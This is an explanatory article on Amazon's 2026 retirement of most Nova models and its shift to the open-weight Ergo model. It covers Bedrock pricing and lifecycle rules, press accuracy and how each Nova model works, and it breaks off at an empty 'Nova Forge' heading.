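# Amazon's 2026 wind-down of most Nova AI models and its move to a single frontier model

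## What is Amazon Nova, and what happened to it in 2026?

Amazon Nova is a family of AI models that Amazon builds itself and sells to businesses through its cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon launched Nova in December 2024 and released a second generation, Nova 2, a year later. In 2026 it withdrew several Nova models. According to Business Insider, it also stopped developing most of the flagship ones and moved people and computing power to a team building a single new model. Amazon released that model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 and does not sell it as part of Nova (Amazon, 2026).

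Much of the press coverage dates from the summer, before anyone outside Amazon knew this. Business Insider reported in July that the new model would probably appear at re:Invent, the conference AWS holds in Las Vegas each December, and that it might carry the Nova name. The model did appear there, but not under the Nova name. Nova still exists in a reduced form. In an overview updated on 22 October 2026, Amazon still offered Nova Micro, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro, a speech model called Nova 2.5 Sonic, and a model that turns text, images and sound into numbers for use in search. Amazon said Nova had more than 50,000 customers.

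### Foundation models and the frontier

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that customers adapt to many tasks. One developer pays to train it, and thousands of companies then use the same model for customer service, contract review or programming.

A customer can adapt the model simply by writing good instructions into each request. Amazon (2024) also offered three more involved methods when it launched Nova. In fine-tuning, AWS trains a private version of the model on labelled examples from the customer's own records. In distillation, AWS trains a smaller model on the outputs of a large one (the teacher), and the smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages in the customer's documents and adds them to the request, so the model can use them in its answer without being retrained.

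Strictly, a "frontier model" is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can stop being one within months without changing. Companies also use the term as marketing. Amazon's headline for the first Nova models promised "frontier intelligence". In the summer of 2026 Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's models, conceded to CNBC that they "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work, a remark quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*. When Amazon calls an effort "frontier", the word describes a goal at least as much as a result.

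### How a customer calls a model and pays for it

Customers use Nova through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS product that offers models from Amazon and other developers. The model runs on AWS's machines and the customer's software sends it requests over the internet, so customers do not receive a copy of the model.

Using a Nova model takes only a few steps, as the sample code in AWS's *Nova Premier* shows. A developer opens an AWS account, generates a key that identifies the account, installs a small software library and writes about a dozen lines of Python. Each request contains the model's ID (for Premier, "amazon.nova-premier-v1:0"), the question and a cap on the length of the reply. AWS runs the model and returns its answer. The ID matters to what happened later in 2026 because AWS withdraws models ID by ID, and code that still contains a withdrawn ID gets an error instead of an answer.

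AWS charges for text by the token, a unit that is a few characters long and often part of a word, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. Input and output tokens usually have different prices. Faisal (2026) reported in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock. At those rates, a customer who sends in 100,000 tokens of contracts and gets back a 2,000-token summary pays 10 cents for the input and 0.6 cents for the output. A company that makes a million such requests pays about $106,000, which is why Amazon emphasizes cost per token when selling its models.

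AWS charges extra for the fastest responses and less for work that can wait. On selected models, it halves the price for requests that customers submit together in a file. Large customers can reserve capacity for a fixed term. For image models, AWS charges per picture.

A model's context window, also measured in tokens, is the most material it can take into account at once. Customers with more than that have to split it up or leave some out. Nova Micro launched with a window of 128,000 tokens, while Nova Lite and Nova Pro had 300,000, which Amazon equated to half an hour of video. Nova Premier had a window of a million tokens, but a single reply was limited to 25,000.

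### Closed and open-weight models

Training a model produces a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Amazon's Nova models were closed, meaning that Amazon kept the weights private and customers could use the models only through a service such as Bedrock. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download, subject to a licence.

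Ergo is open-weight. Customers can use it through Bedrock, as they would a Nova model, or download it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and run it themselves (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Few customers will find it easy to run themselves, because Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it takes up about 550 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

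According to Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, the industry tends to regard open models as less secure, and closed models as more expensive and harder to customise but ready to use immediately. Amazon sold fine-tuning for Nova from the first day, and Nova Forge, a service it added in December 2025, lets customers mix their own data into earlier stages of training. Herrera's claim that other companies cannot fine-tune closed models is therefore too strong for Nova. However, customers of a closed model do not have a copy of the original weights, so they cannot keep running the model if its developer withdraws it. A company that has downloaded Ergo can keep running it even if AWS later removes it from Bedrock.

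### Builder, host and chip maker

Amazon builds its own AI models, including Nova, hosts other companies' models, and designs chips. Model building is the smallest of these three businesses commercially. The chips include the Trainium line, which is used to train and run AI models and competes with Nvidia's chips.

Forrester's *What we saw at AWS re:Invent 2025* compares AWS to a grocery store for AI models, with Nova as the store brand. Bedrock customers can choose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and many others, and AWS earns money whichever they choose. The sample requests in AWS's *Overview* of Bedrock use one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, but none from Nova. AI companies also rent AWS's data centres for their own work. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*, OpenAI has committed to $138 billion of computing from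 AWS and Anthropic to more than $100 billion.

So a customer who switched from Nova to Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock remained an AWS customer, and Amazon could cut back its own models without leaving the AI business. It still had reasons to keep building them. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) reported that by late 2025 Amazon was trying to present itself as more than a cheap place to run other companies' models. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Amazon often makes in-house versions of the services it sells, and that Ergo "keeps them in the model game" without putting Amazon ahead of anyone.

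Ergo draws on all three businesses. An Amazon team built it, Bedrock hosts it, and Amazon says it designed the model together with a new chip system, Trainium3SR (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). That system is for running finished models (inference), not training them.

### Ending development, marking for removal, switching off

News reports in July 2026 said Amazon was "winding down" or "deprecating" its Nova models. The reports used these terms for three separate events that affected the models' users in very different ways.

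In maintenance mode, which Amazon staff call KTLO ("keep the lights on"), a company stops developing a model but leaves it running. This is an internal decision about where engineers spend their time, and customers may notice only that improvements stop. AWS has no public status for it, and outsiders know that Nova models entered this mode only because employees told Business Insider.

Legacy, by contrast, is a formal Bedrock status for a model that still works but that AWS has scheduled for removal. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives the rules for the Nova models and all others launched before 7 September 2026. A model stays on Bedrock for at least twelve months, ending with a Legacy period of at least six months. During that period, new customers cannot start using the model, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. Nobody can start a new fine-tuning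 job on it or reserve new capacity.

Requests to a model fail on or soon after its end-of-life (EOL) date. AWS does not automatically move customers to another model, so they have to change their own code before that date unless they have privately arranged continued access with the model's developer.

Ergo comes under a newer policy because it arrived after 7 September. The three states are the same, but AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives a notice period of either six months or 45 days, and customers have to check which applies to their model.

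The three events can happen separately. Amazon had released Nova 2 Omni only as a preview, and employees described it as being in maintenance mode. But as eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) pointed out, Amazon had published no end-of-life date for it by the end of July. The report about Omni was therefore evidence of reduced effort, but not of a shutdown. AWS did switch off the first Nova Sonic, a speech model, in September 2026, but this was ordinary product turnover, since Amazon carried on developing its successors.

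Legacy status alone is poor evidence of a change of strategy, because AWS often applies it to other companies' models too. On 30 September 2026 it moved a large group of them to Legacy, including models from Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed on 8 October. Nova's case looked different because several models were dropped from Bedrock without an obvious replacement from Amazon, and because the reports of maintenance mode came within days of job cuts in the division that had built the models.

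AWS had marked Premier, Canvas (which made images) and Reel (which made video) as Legacy in March, about four months before Business Insider's report, so customers who read their AWS notices already knew those models would be retired. The July report gave a reason and added Omni to the list.

### Timeline

- 3 December 2024: Amazon launched Nova at re:Invent with five models ready for use, as announced in AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).
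- 30 April 2025: Nova Premier, the most capable of the first generation, went on general release, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025).
- 2 December 2025: At the next re:Invent, Amazon (2025) introduced four new models, the Nova 2 generation, along with Nova Forge and Nova Act, a service for building software agents that operate a web browser.
- 17 December 2025: Chief executive Andy Jassy put models, chips and quantum computing under DeSantis and named the researcher Pieter Abbeel to lead frontier model research, in a memo that Amazon published and that Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) covered the same day.
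- 13 and 30 March 2026: AWS moved Premier and the first Sonic to Legacy, and then Canvas and Reel, by the dates in an earlier edition of AWS's *Model lifecycle*.
- 22 July 2026: Amazon confirmed to GeekWire that it had cut an unspecified number of jobs in its AGI (artificial general intelligence) organisation, the division behind Nova, and in the same week it told GeekWire that it was closing the division's San Francisco site.
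- 28 July 2026: Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of its flagship Nova models in favour of Abbeel's project, a story that reached a wider audience through a Reuters account, reprinted as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*.
- 14 and 30 September 2026: The first Sonic reached end of life on the date that AWS had also set for Premier, and Canvas and Reel followed at the end of the month.
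- 1 December 2026: Amazon released Ergo at re:Invent, the first model from Abbeel's team, Frontier Model Research.

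## What did Business Insider report, and how much of it is confirmed?

Most of what Business Insider reported on 28 July 2026 turned out to be right. AWS had already scheduled the removal of three of the four models the article named, and the new model appeared at re:Invent as predicted. Other parts of the story still depend on unnamed employees, most importantly the claim that Amazon had stopped developing Nova 2 Omni. Amazon also has not disclosed how many people or how much computing power it moved to Frontier Model Research (FMR), Pieter Abbeel's team.

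Business Insider cited people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account in Asharq Al-Awsat. Shopifreaks' *Amazon overhauls its AI strategy, sunsetting most of its flagship models* (2026) adds that "several Amazon employees" described the four models as being in KTLO ("keep the lights on") mode. The most detailed retelling is 李's Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* (roughly, "With computing power limited, Amazon cuts several in-house AI models and goes all in on a 'flagship model'").

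The story came down to six claims:

| Claim in July 2026 | Basis at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon is winding down Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas | Unnamed insiders, plus AWS notices for all but Omni | Canvas and Reel are gone; AWS's pages conflict on Premier; Omni has no published end date |
| All four are in KTLO mode | Several unnamed employees | Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied it |
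| Resources are moving to FMR | Unnamed insiders; Amazon had announced the team itself in December 2025 | FMR released a large model, but Amazon gave no figures for the move |
| A new flagship model will appear at re:Invent | Unnamed insiders | Correct: Amazon released Ergo there on 1 December |
| The new model may carry the Nova name | Unnamed insiders | It does not |
| Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Nova Forge and Nova Act will continue | Amazon or insiders, depending on the account | By autumn AWS had set no end date for either of the two models |

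### The four models

AWS's public lifecycle page confirms the planned removal of Premier, Canvas and Reel. AWS had moved all three to Legacy in March and had published their September removal dates by the end of May at the latest. The version of the page that gives those dates still lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as due for removal on 31 May. When Reuters wrote in July that Amazon "has begun deprecating" most of its flagship models, Canvas was nine weeks from removal.

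The model retirements did not follow from the July layoffs, though coverage the week after the layoffs put the two side by side, and a reader could easily take them for a single decision. AWS gave notice on Premier in March, more than four months before the layoffs. That was less than three months after Andy Jassy put the Nova models under Peter DeSantis, and the retirements may well have followed from that December reorganisation.

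A Legacy notice doesn't include a reason, but Business Insider's sources said the reason was that Amazon had stopped developing these models and was putting its effort elsewhere.

AWS has since removed Canvas and Reel, and the autumn edition of its lifecycle page lists both among the models that no longer answer requests. AWS had set 14 September as Premier's last day, but a version of Premier's AWS model page from later that month still gave its status as Legacy and 31 October as the earliest date it could end. The autumn edition of the lifecycle page doesn't list Premier among the models awaiting removal or those already removed. AWS clearly meant to retire Premier, but these pages don't establish the day it stopped working.

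The employees are the only source for the remaining model, Omni. It handled the widest range of material of the Nova 2 models. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025) describes a single model that accepts text, images, video and speech and produces text and images. Only Nova Forge customers could get early access, and they had to ask their AWS account team for it.

Omni is also missing from AWS's *Amazon*, a catalogue of Amazon's models on Bedrock from the spring of 2026, and from both editions of the lifecycle page. Since AWS had never listed it as a regular product, Amazon could stop work on it without public notice. 李 pointed out that Omni was a highlight of Amazon's re:Invent 2025 and lost its priority within a year. If the employees were right, this was the most surprising part of the story, because Omni belonged to a newer generation than Premier, Canvas and Reel.

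### Was it "most" of Nova?

Reuters wrote that Amazon was winding down "most of its flagship" Nova models, but some headlines and summaries omitted the word "flagship". The Next Web wrote "most of its Nova AI models" in its headline, and The Decoder wrote "most of its in-house Nova models" in the text of *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*.

The spring catalogue lists ten Nova models, counting the two generations of Sonic separately, and Omni makes eleven. Business Insider named four of them. It did not list Nova Micro, Nova Lite or Nova Pro, the cheaper first-generation models for everyday text and document work, as being wound down or as continuing. In the autumn, AWS had still not scheduled any of the three for removal.

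Whether the four models make up most of the flagship ones depends on what counts as a flagship. Premier and Omni were the top models of their generations in different ways, and Canvas and Reel were the only Nova models dedicated to making images and video. If all four count as flagships, "most" is fair. But a customer who used Nova Pro to summarise contracts had no reason in July to think it was about to be discontinued.

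### "Supported for existing customers"

Several outlets that retold the story reassured readers that the four models would stay available. The Next Web wrote that they "stay supported for existing customers", and The Decoder wrote that they "stay online". Enterprise DNA (2026), writing for businesses that build on Bedrock, said existing customers "can keep using them".

For three of the four models, that was true only for weeks. On the day of the report, Premier was 48 days from its scheduled removal, and Canvas and Reel were 64 days from theirs. A company that made product videos with Reel once a quarter might already have lost access under the 15-day inactivity rule. Neither The Next Web nor The Decoder mentioned the September removal dates.

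The mistake probably came from the usual definition of KTLO, which Shopifreaks gives as software that "remains supported for existing customers". When writers applied that definition to Premier, Canvas and Reel, they implied that Amazon had committed to keeping them running, which it had not.

eWeek got this right two days after the report. It printed the September deadlines, kept them apart from the employees' description of KTLO, and told customers to finish testing replacements before the deadlines rather than wait for a new Amazon model that the company had not confirmed. That was sound advice, since Ergo came out eleven weeks after Premier's scheduled end and two months after Canvas and Reel had gone. Ergo is also a model for programming and office tasks, so it would not have replaced an image or video generator anyway.

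### Amazon's reply

Amazon responded through a spokesperson, and outlets carried different parts of the response. The Reuters account in Asharq Al-Awsat has the fullest version. "We continually evolve our model lineup based on what customers need", the spokesperson said, adding that Amazon would continue to "invest in and support the Nova models our customers rely on today" and was also investing in "the next generation of frontier model research". The spokesperson told Business Insider that AI models "remain one of the most important things we're working on". 李 and MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026) also report Amazon's assurance that it supports models already in production and gives customers clear migration paths.

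The spokesperson rejected only the idea that Amazon was giving up on building models, which Business Insider had not reported. The publication had reported that Amazon was dropping some models to concentrate on another, and the reply is compatible with every part of that story. In the published replies, the spokesperson neither disputed nor confirmed the list of four models, the KTLO label, the transfer of resources or the plan for re:Invent.

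The sentence about continuing to invest in Nova sounds most like a denial, but the spokesperson limited it to the models that "customers rely on today" and did not say which those were. It would contradict the employees if it covered Premier, Canvas, Reel and Omni. If it meant Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic, both the spokesperson and the employees could be right. The spokesperson also mentioned migration paths, which fits the employees' account because customers need a migration path only when the model they use is going away.

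### The shift to Frontier Model Research

Part of this claim was on record long before July. Jassy's December 2025 memo, which Amazon published, put both Nova and Abbeel's team under DeSantis. According to the insiders, FMR had also become the company's top AI priority, and engineers and computing power were moving to it from Nova.

Ergo supports them up to a point. FMR signed Amazon's announcement of the model, and training a model with 1.1 trillion parameters takes a great deal of computing power. But some of that power could have come from new purchases rather than from Nova's share. Amazon has not published staff numbers for the two efforts or said how it divided its chips between them. There is therefore good evidence for the direction of the shift, but its size is unknown.

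### The new model and its name

The prediction about re:Invent was the easiest claim to test, and it proved correct when Amazon launched Ergo there, as Mzekandaba reported. At the end of July, eWeek noted, Amazon had not confirmed a date or disclosed anything about the model's design, performance or price. Amazon has not explicitly said that Ergo is the model Business Insider's sources described. The evidence for that is that the same team released Ergo at the predicted event four months later.

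Ergo still differs from what the July coverage led readers to expect. Reuters, The Next Web and eWeek wrote about a new flagship without mentioning that others might be able to download it. In its announcement, Amazon presents the open weights as one of the main selling points, along with speed and cost.

Business Insider's reporting differed from events only on the Nova name. It wrote that the model *could* appear under the Nova brand, which did not happen, but it would be unfair to count this as an error because it was presented only as a possibility.

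### What Amazon kept, and why Sonic causes confusion

Accounts of the July report name four products that would continue: Nova 2 Lite, a low-cost model for text, images and video; the speech model Nova 2 Sonic; Nova Forge; and Nova Act. The accounts disagree about who said this and what "continue" means. According to The Next Web, Amazon itself said the products would stay. eWeek attributes the list to Business Insider's reporting and describes the products as "continuing in development". 李 says they would keep getting maintenance and support, which is much less than development. 李 adds that several employees complained of hearing little about Nova's future and that people inside the company were unsure where the products were heading.

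eWeek's wording has held up best for Sonic, since Amazon was offering a newer version, Nova 2.5 Sonic, by October. The evidence on Lite shows only that it remained on sale, not that Amazon is working on a successor. In September, AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* still gave no end-of-life date for the model, only a guarantee that it would not end before 2 December 2026. AWS had not moved it to Legacy by mid-October, so under the usual six months' notice it should last until at least mid-April 2027.

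Sonic does not belong on the list of models that Amazon was winding down, because customers of the first Nova Sonic could move to Nova 2 Sonic. Customers who made images with Canvas or video with Reel had no newer Amazon model generally available to move to. A list compiled from AWS's table alone would have included Sonic, because the first version had the same Legacy and end-of-life dates as Premier.

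## Which models made up the Nova family, and how did they work?

Most Nova models took in text, images or video and replied in text. Canvas made images, Reel made video, and the Sonic models held spoken conversations. Amazon has outlined how it built the first Sonic and the five models it launched in 2024, but it has disclosed almost nothing about how it built Premier or the Nova 2 models.

The family came to thirteen models, counting each version of Sonic separately, plus two services, Nova Act and Nova Forge.

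| Model or service | First offered | Takes in | Produces | Context window (tokens) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | December 2024 | Text | Text | 128,000 | On sale |
| Nova Lite | December 2024 | Text, images, video | Text | 300,000 | No end date set, but missing from Amazon's October line-up |
| Nova Pro | December 2024 | Text, images, video | Text | 300,000 | On sale |
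| Nova Canvas | December 2024 | Text, images | Images | – | Switched off in September |
| Nova Reel | December 2024 | Text, images | Video | – | Switched off in September |
| Nova Sonic | April 2025 | Speech | Speech and a transcript | 300,000 | Switched off in September |
| Nova Premier | April 2025 | Text, images, video | Text | 1 million | Due to end in September; AWS's pages conflict |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | Text, images, video | Text | 1 million | On sale |
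| Nova 2 Pro | December 2025 | Text, images, video, audio | Text | 1 million | Preview; no sign of a general release |
| Nova 2 Omni | December 2025 | Text, images, video, audio | Text, images | 1 million | Preview; in maintenance mode, according to employees |
| Nova 2 Sonic | December 2025 | Speech, text | Speech, text | 1 million | No end date set; a newer version is on sale |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | By spring 2026 | Text, images, video, audio | Numbers for use in search | 8,000 | On sale |
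| Nova 2.5 Sonic | By October 2026 | Speech, text | Speech, text | Not stated | On sale |
| Nova Act | December 2025 | Instructions, web pages | Actions in a browser | – | On sale |
| Nova Forge | December 2025 | A customer's own data | Custom models | – | On sale; now covers Ergo too |

The statuses come from Amazon's 22 October overview and the autumn edition of AWS's lifecycle page, so they could be out of date if anything changed in the last few weeks.

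### Micro, Lite and Pro

The three everyday models of December 2024 offered customers a choice between speed and ability. Micro, the fastest, produced about 210 tokens a second, compared with 157 for Lite and 100 for Pro, according to Amazon's (2025) technical report on the first generation. A company could use Micro to sort incoming support messages and keep Pro for the few that needed careful reading. Lite and Pro also accepted images and video but ignored the soundtrack. All three were generally available from the first day.

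Amazon built the Nova models on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer repeatedly weighs the tokens in its input against one another, so it represents "bank" differently in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

Amazon trained the models in stages:

1. **Pretraining.** Amazon started with a very large mixture of text and other media. Some of it was licensed, some belonged to Amazon, and the rest came from open datasets and other public sources. It covered more than 200 languages, with an emphasis on fifteen of them. At this stage a language model typically practises predicting the next token. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it tends to continue a question rather than answer it.
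2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Amazon then trained the models on instructions paired with good responses, including some pairs that contained images. This teaches a model to do what a request asks.
3. **Training a reward model.** People compared alternative answers, and Amazon used their choices to train a second model that scores answers by how much a person would probably like them.
4. **Learning from preferences.** Amazon used two methods here. In proximal policy optimisation, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps so that the model doesn't drift too far at once. Direct preference optimisation needs no separate scorer. It takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one people preferred relative to the one they rejected.

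Amazon wrote that the models went through the fine-tuning stages repeatedly. Its description would fit most language models of that period. Amazon did not publish the details that would set Nova apart, namely the number of parameters in each model, the amount of training data and the proportions of the mixture, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between Micro and Pro comes from size and how much from training.

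### Canvas and Reel

Amazon instead built the two creative models as latent diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a picture or video is left.

A network called a variational autoencoder first learns to compress images into a much smaller set of numbers, the latent, and to expand a latent back into an image. In the usual method, developers then add noise to the latents of real pictures and train a second network, the diffusion model, to take the noise out again with the caption as a guide. When a customer asks for a new picture, the process runs as follows:

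1. A text encoder converts the prompt into a form that can steer the diffusion model.
2. The software fills a blank latent with random numbers.
3. The diffusion model removes a little of the noise, then repeats this many times, and at each pass the prompt influences what emerges.
4. The autoencoder expands the clean latent into an image, or into the frames of a video.

Without the compression, the diffusion model would have to process about 133 million pixels at every pass. A Reel clip lasted six seconds at 720p resolution and 24 frames a second, for a total of 144 frames.

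Amazon trained both models in two phases, pretraining and fine-tuning. It described the models' parts but did not give their sizes or the number of passes needed to produce a finished picture.

Canvas could produce images of up to 4.2 million pixels, in shapes from a tall 1:4 to a wide 4:1. Customers could supply reference pictures to set the style or colours. To edit an existing picture, they described an area in words, such as "the sofa", and Canvas repainted either that area or its surroundings. It could also remove the background and leave the subject untouched, which is useful for selling products online.

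Canvas and Reel both became generally available in December 2024. Reel made videos from a text prompt, with or without a starting picture, and supported more than 20 camera movements, including "zoom" and "dolly forward". In April 2025 Amazon released Reel 1.1, which joined several six-second scenes into a video of up to two minutes in a consistent style, according to Fast Feed's *Amazon plays catchup with new Nova AI models*.

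### Sonic

Older voice assistants chain together three systems. The first transcribes what the caller said, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The transcript loses information such as tone. A caller can say "that's fine" with relief or irritation, and the language model gets the same words in both cases.

Sonic, which Amazon introduced on 8 April 2025, replaced the chain with one model. In its technical report, Amazon describes a speech encoder that converts sound into a form the core model can process, a core transformer that generates the reply, and a speech renderer that turns the reply into audio. Amazon trained the core on text and speech together through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and preference tuning. At every stage, it optimised for accurate understanding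 and an expressive voice. As a result, Sonic could adapt its tone to the caller's tone as well as their words.

Fast Feed describes Sonic as a single model that converts speech to text and then text back to audio. Customers received a transcript along with the spoken reply. But Sonic also responds to tone, which a plain transcript would not convey, so its core model must receive some information about the sound as well. Amazon has not published the format of that information.

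Conversation also needs a different kind of connection from the one used for text models, where the customer's software sends a complete request and waits for a response. For Sonic, AWS added a connection to Bedrock that carries audio in both directions at once, as its *Announcing Amazon Nova Sonic, a new speech-to-speech model* (2025) explains. Sonic used context to distinguish a pause from the end of a speaker's turn. It kept processing incoming sound while it played a reply, so if a caller interrupted, it could stop and continue from there. It could also call tools, for example to look up a booking in an airline's system.

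The first version of Nova Sonic had limits that mattered to call centres. A connection lasted at most eight minutes, and each customer could have only 20 open at a time, according to Neowin's *Amazon announces Nova Sonic audio model, claiming to outperform OpenAI and Google*. Sonic handled only English at launch, but AWS added Spanish in June 2025 and French, Italian and German in July.

Nova 2 Sonic became generally available on 2 December 2025. It added Hindi and Portuguese, and its context window was more than three times as large as its predecessor's. Users could switch between speaking and typing mid-session, and developers could adjust how the model took turns. The most practical change was asynchronous tool calling, which AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic for real-time conversational AI* (2025) lists among the new features. If a bank's system needs ten seconds to find a payment,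 Nova 2 Sonic can keep talking to the caller while it waits. Nova 2.5 Sonic kept the same seven languages, and Amazon says it responds faster and is better at calling tools and following instructions.

### Premier

Premier was meant to be the most capable model of the first generation. Amazon announced it at the December 2024 launch and promised it for the first quarter of 2025, but did not make it generally available until 30 April. It accepted the same types of input as Pro and produced the same types of output. Besides being more capable, it differed mainly in its million-token context window, which Amazon said was equivalent to a 90-minute video or a document of more than 400 pages.

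In September 2026, shortly before its scheduled end, Premier cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens on AWS. At those rates, the summary of 100,000 tokens of contracts cost 27.5 cents, versus 10.6 cents with Ergo. AWS had advertised Micro and Lite at launch as "very low cost".

These prices gave customers a reason to use Premier sparingly. In *Amazon Nova Premier*, Danilo Poccia of AWS describes an investment research system in which Premier only supervises. When an analyst asks about trends in renewable energy, Premier breaks the question down and chooses which of several assistants should work on it. The assistants run on the cheaper Nova Pro, and each searches a different kind of financial data. Premier then combines their findings into a report for the analyst to review.

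Amazon's technical report on Premier, an addendum to the one on the first generation, consists largely of test results and safety evaluations. Amazon (2025) mentions that Premier went through pretraining and post-training but does not describe either stage or give the model's size. Premier may have been trained the same way as Pro, but Amazon has not confirmed this.

### Distillation, with Premier as teacher

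Premier could also serve as the teacher in distillation, with Pro, Lite or Micro as the student. Distillation suits a company that needs one task done at high volume and doesn't need a large model's other abilities. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025) dates the feature's full release to 1 May 2025, the day after Premier's.

1. The customer picks a teacher and a student. AWS advised customers to test several teachers on the task first, and to choose the student by its speed, because the finished model responds as quickly as the student did before. If the student already does the task well, AWS recommended using it as it is.
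2. The customer collects prompts that are typical of the task. For ordinary fine-tuning, somebody also has to write a good answer to each one. For distillation the prompts are enough, and customers can take them from the logs of an application that is already running, according to AWS.
3. Bedrock sends the prompts to the teacher and saves its responses.
4. Bedrock fine-tunes the student on the prompts and the teacher's responses, so that it learns to answer as the teacher would. This is the procedure in AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock*.
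5. The customer compares the new model with the teacher and, if the results are good enough, puts it into service. Only that customer can use it.

Poccia applied this to the investment example. Premier ran as supervisor on many financial questions while the system recorded its inputs and outputs. Those recordings became training data for Nova Micro, and the customised Micro then replaced Premier as supervisor, reducing cost and delay.

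AWS also distilled Premier into Pro to make Pro better at choosing software tools and calling them correctly. The distilled Pro was 20% more accurate at this than the ordinary Pro and consistently matched Premier, while keeping Pro's speed and price. Across all the models in the service, AWS advertised distilled versions as up to 500% faster and up to 75% cheaper than the originals, with an accuracy loss of less than 2% on tasks such as answering from retrieved documents.

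The gain is also limited to the task used in training. A Micro trained to supervise financial research is no better at translating contracts, and might be worse. Because the student is trained on the teacher's responses, it also learns the teacher's mistakes unless the customer filters them out.

A distilled model doesn't need its teacher to run, so Premier's retirement did not in itself stop its student models from working. But Amazon lost its best teacher model, and in the October overview it recommends distilling from Nova Pro, which had been one of Premier's students.

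### Nova 2 and extended thinking

Amazon announced four Nova 2 models in December 2025. Only two of them, 2 Lite and 2 Sonic, were generally available, according to the consultancy Cloudvisor. The other two, 2 Pro and 2 Omni, were in preview, and Nova Forge customers got early access to them.

Nova 2 Lite took the same inputs as the first Lite, but its context window was more than three times as large, and AWS allowed replies of up to 64,000 tokens, compared with 25,000 for Premier. In the Nova 2 technical report, Amazon wrote that 2 Lite beat Premier at multi-step problems at a seventh of the cost, which largely explains why Amazon was phasing out Premier within a few months. Nova 2 Pro also accepted audio, as did Omni, which could also generate and edit images.

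Nova 2 Lite, 2 Pro and Omni shared a new feature called "extended thinking", in which the model generates intermediate steps before it answers. Language models often do better on hard problems when they can first try an approach, find an error and start again. The steps are extra tokens, so the customer waits longer and the request takes more computing, which would be wasteful for a simple question such as "Where is my order?"

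Developers could therefore turn the thinking off or set it to low, medium or high for each request, which let one application use all the settings with a single model. An online shop might leave it off for order enquiries, use low for refund disputes and use high for finding a fault in its payment software. 2 Lite's accuracy on a set of coding problems rose with the amount of thinking.

Amazon has explained how to use the control, but not how it trained the models to reason or whether the low setting limits the number of tokens or just instructs the model to be brief. The Nova 2 report also omits the models' architecture, size and training stages, and contains less about training than the report from a year earlier.

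Amazon also did not say how Omni generated images. Canvas used diffusion. Omni might have had a diffusion component attached to a language model, or it might have generated images piece by piece, as it did text. In blind comparisons, judges clearly preferred Omni's images to those from Canvas. Omni would have been the natural replacement for Canvas, but Amazon retired Canvas without releasing Omni.

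Amazon presented Nova 2 Pro as the most intelligent model of its generation, yet it was missing from the Bedrock catalogue the following spring and from Amazon's October overview. Accounts of Business Insider's July report list it neither among the models being wound down nor among those that would continue. In October, Amazon still described the first Nova Pro, by then almost two years old, as its "most capable multimodal model". That description was hard to defend even within the October line-up, because in Amazon's own tests the cheaper Nova 2 Lite had outscored the old Pro on most measures, including mathematics, where it scored 91% to the Pro's 7%. The simplest explanation for Nova 2 Pro's absence is that it never left preview.

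### Nova Act and the embeddings model

Nova Act's browser agents are meant for business systems that other software can't easily connect to, so employees copy data between web pages by hand. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, tries it out online, refines it in Python and then runs it on AWS. Typical jobs are updating customer records, submitting health insurance claims and testing whether a shop's checkout works.

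The service runs on a version of Nova 2 Lite that Amazon customised with reinforcement learning. The model identifies what is on the page, breaks the task into steps, and clicks, types or scrolls. Amazon reported 90% reliability on workflows built by early customers when it released the service in December 2025. Those workflows presumably suited the tool. Even so, a failure rate of one in ten would be too high for insurance claims unless somebody checked the results.

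The embeddings model converts a passage, picture, recording or video into a list of numbers instead of generating text or speech. Things with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can find a photograph from a written description, or pick out the paragraphs that another model needs to answer a question. The model covers text in more than 200 languages and takes up to 8,000 tokens at a time, so customers have to split long documents. It offers lists in four lengths. Amazon trained it with Matryoshka Representation Learning, named after the Russian nesting dolls, so that the first part of a long list also works as a shorter list. Shorter lists are cheaper to store and quicker to search, but somewhat less precise.

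### Nova Forge

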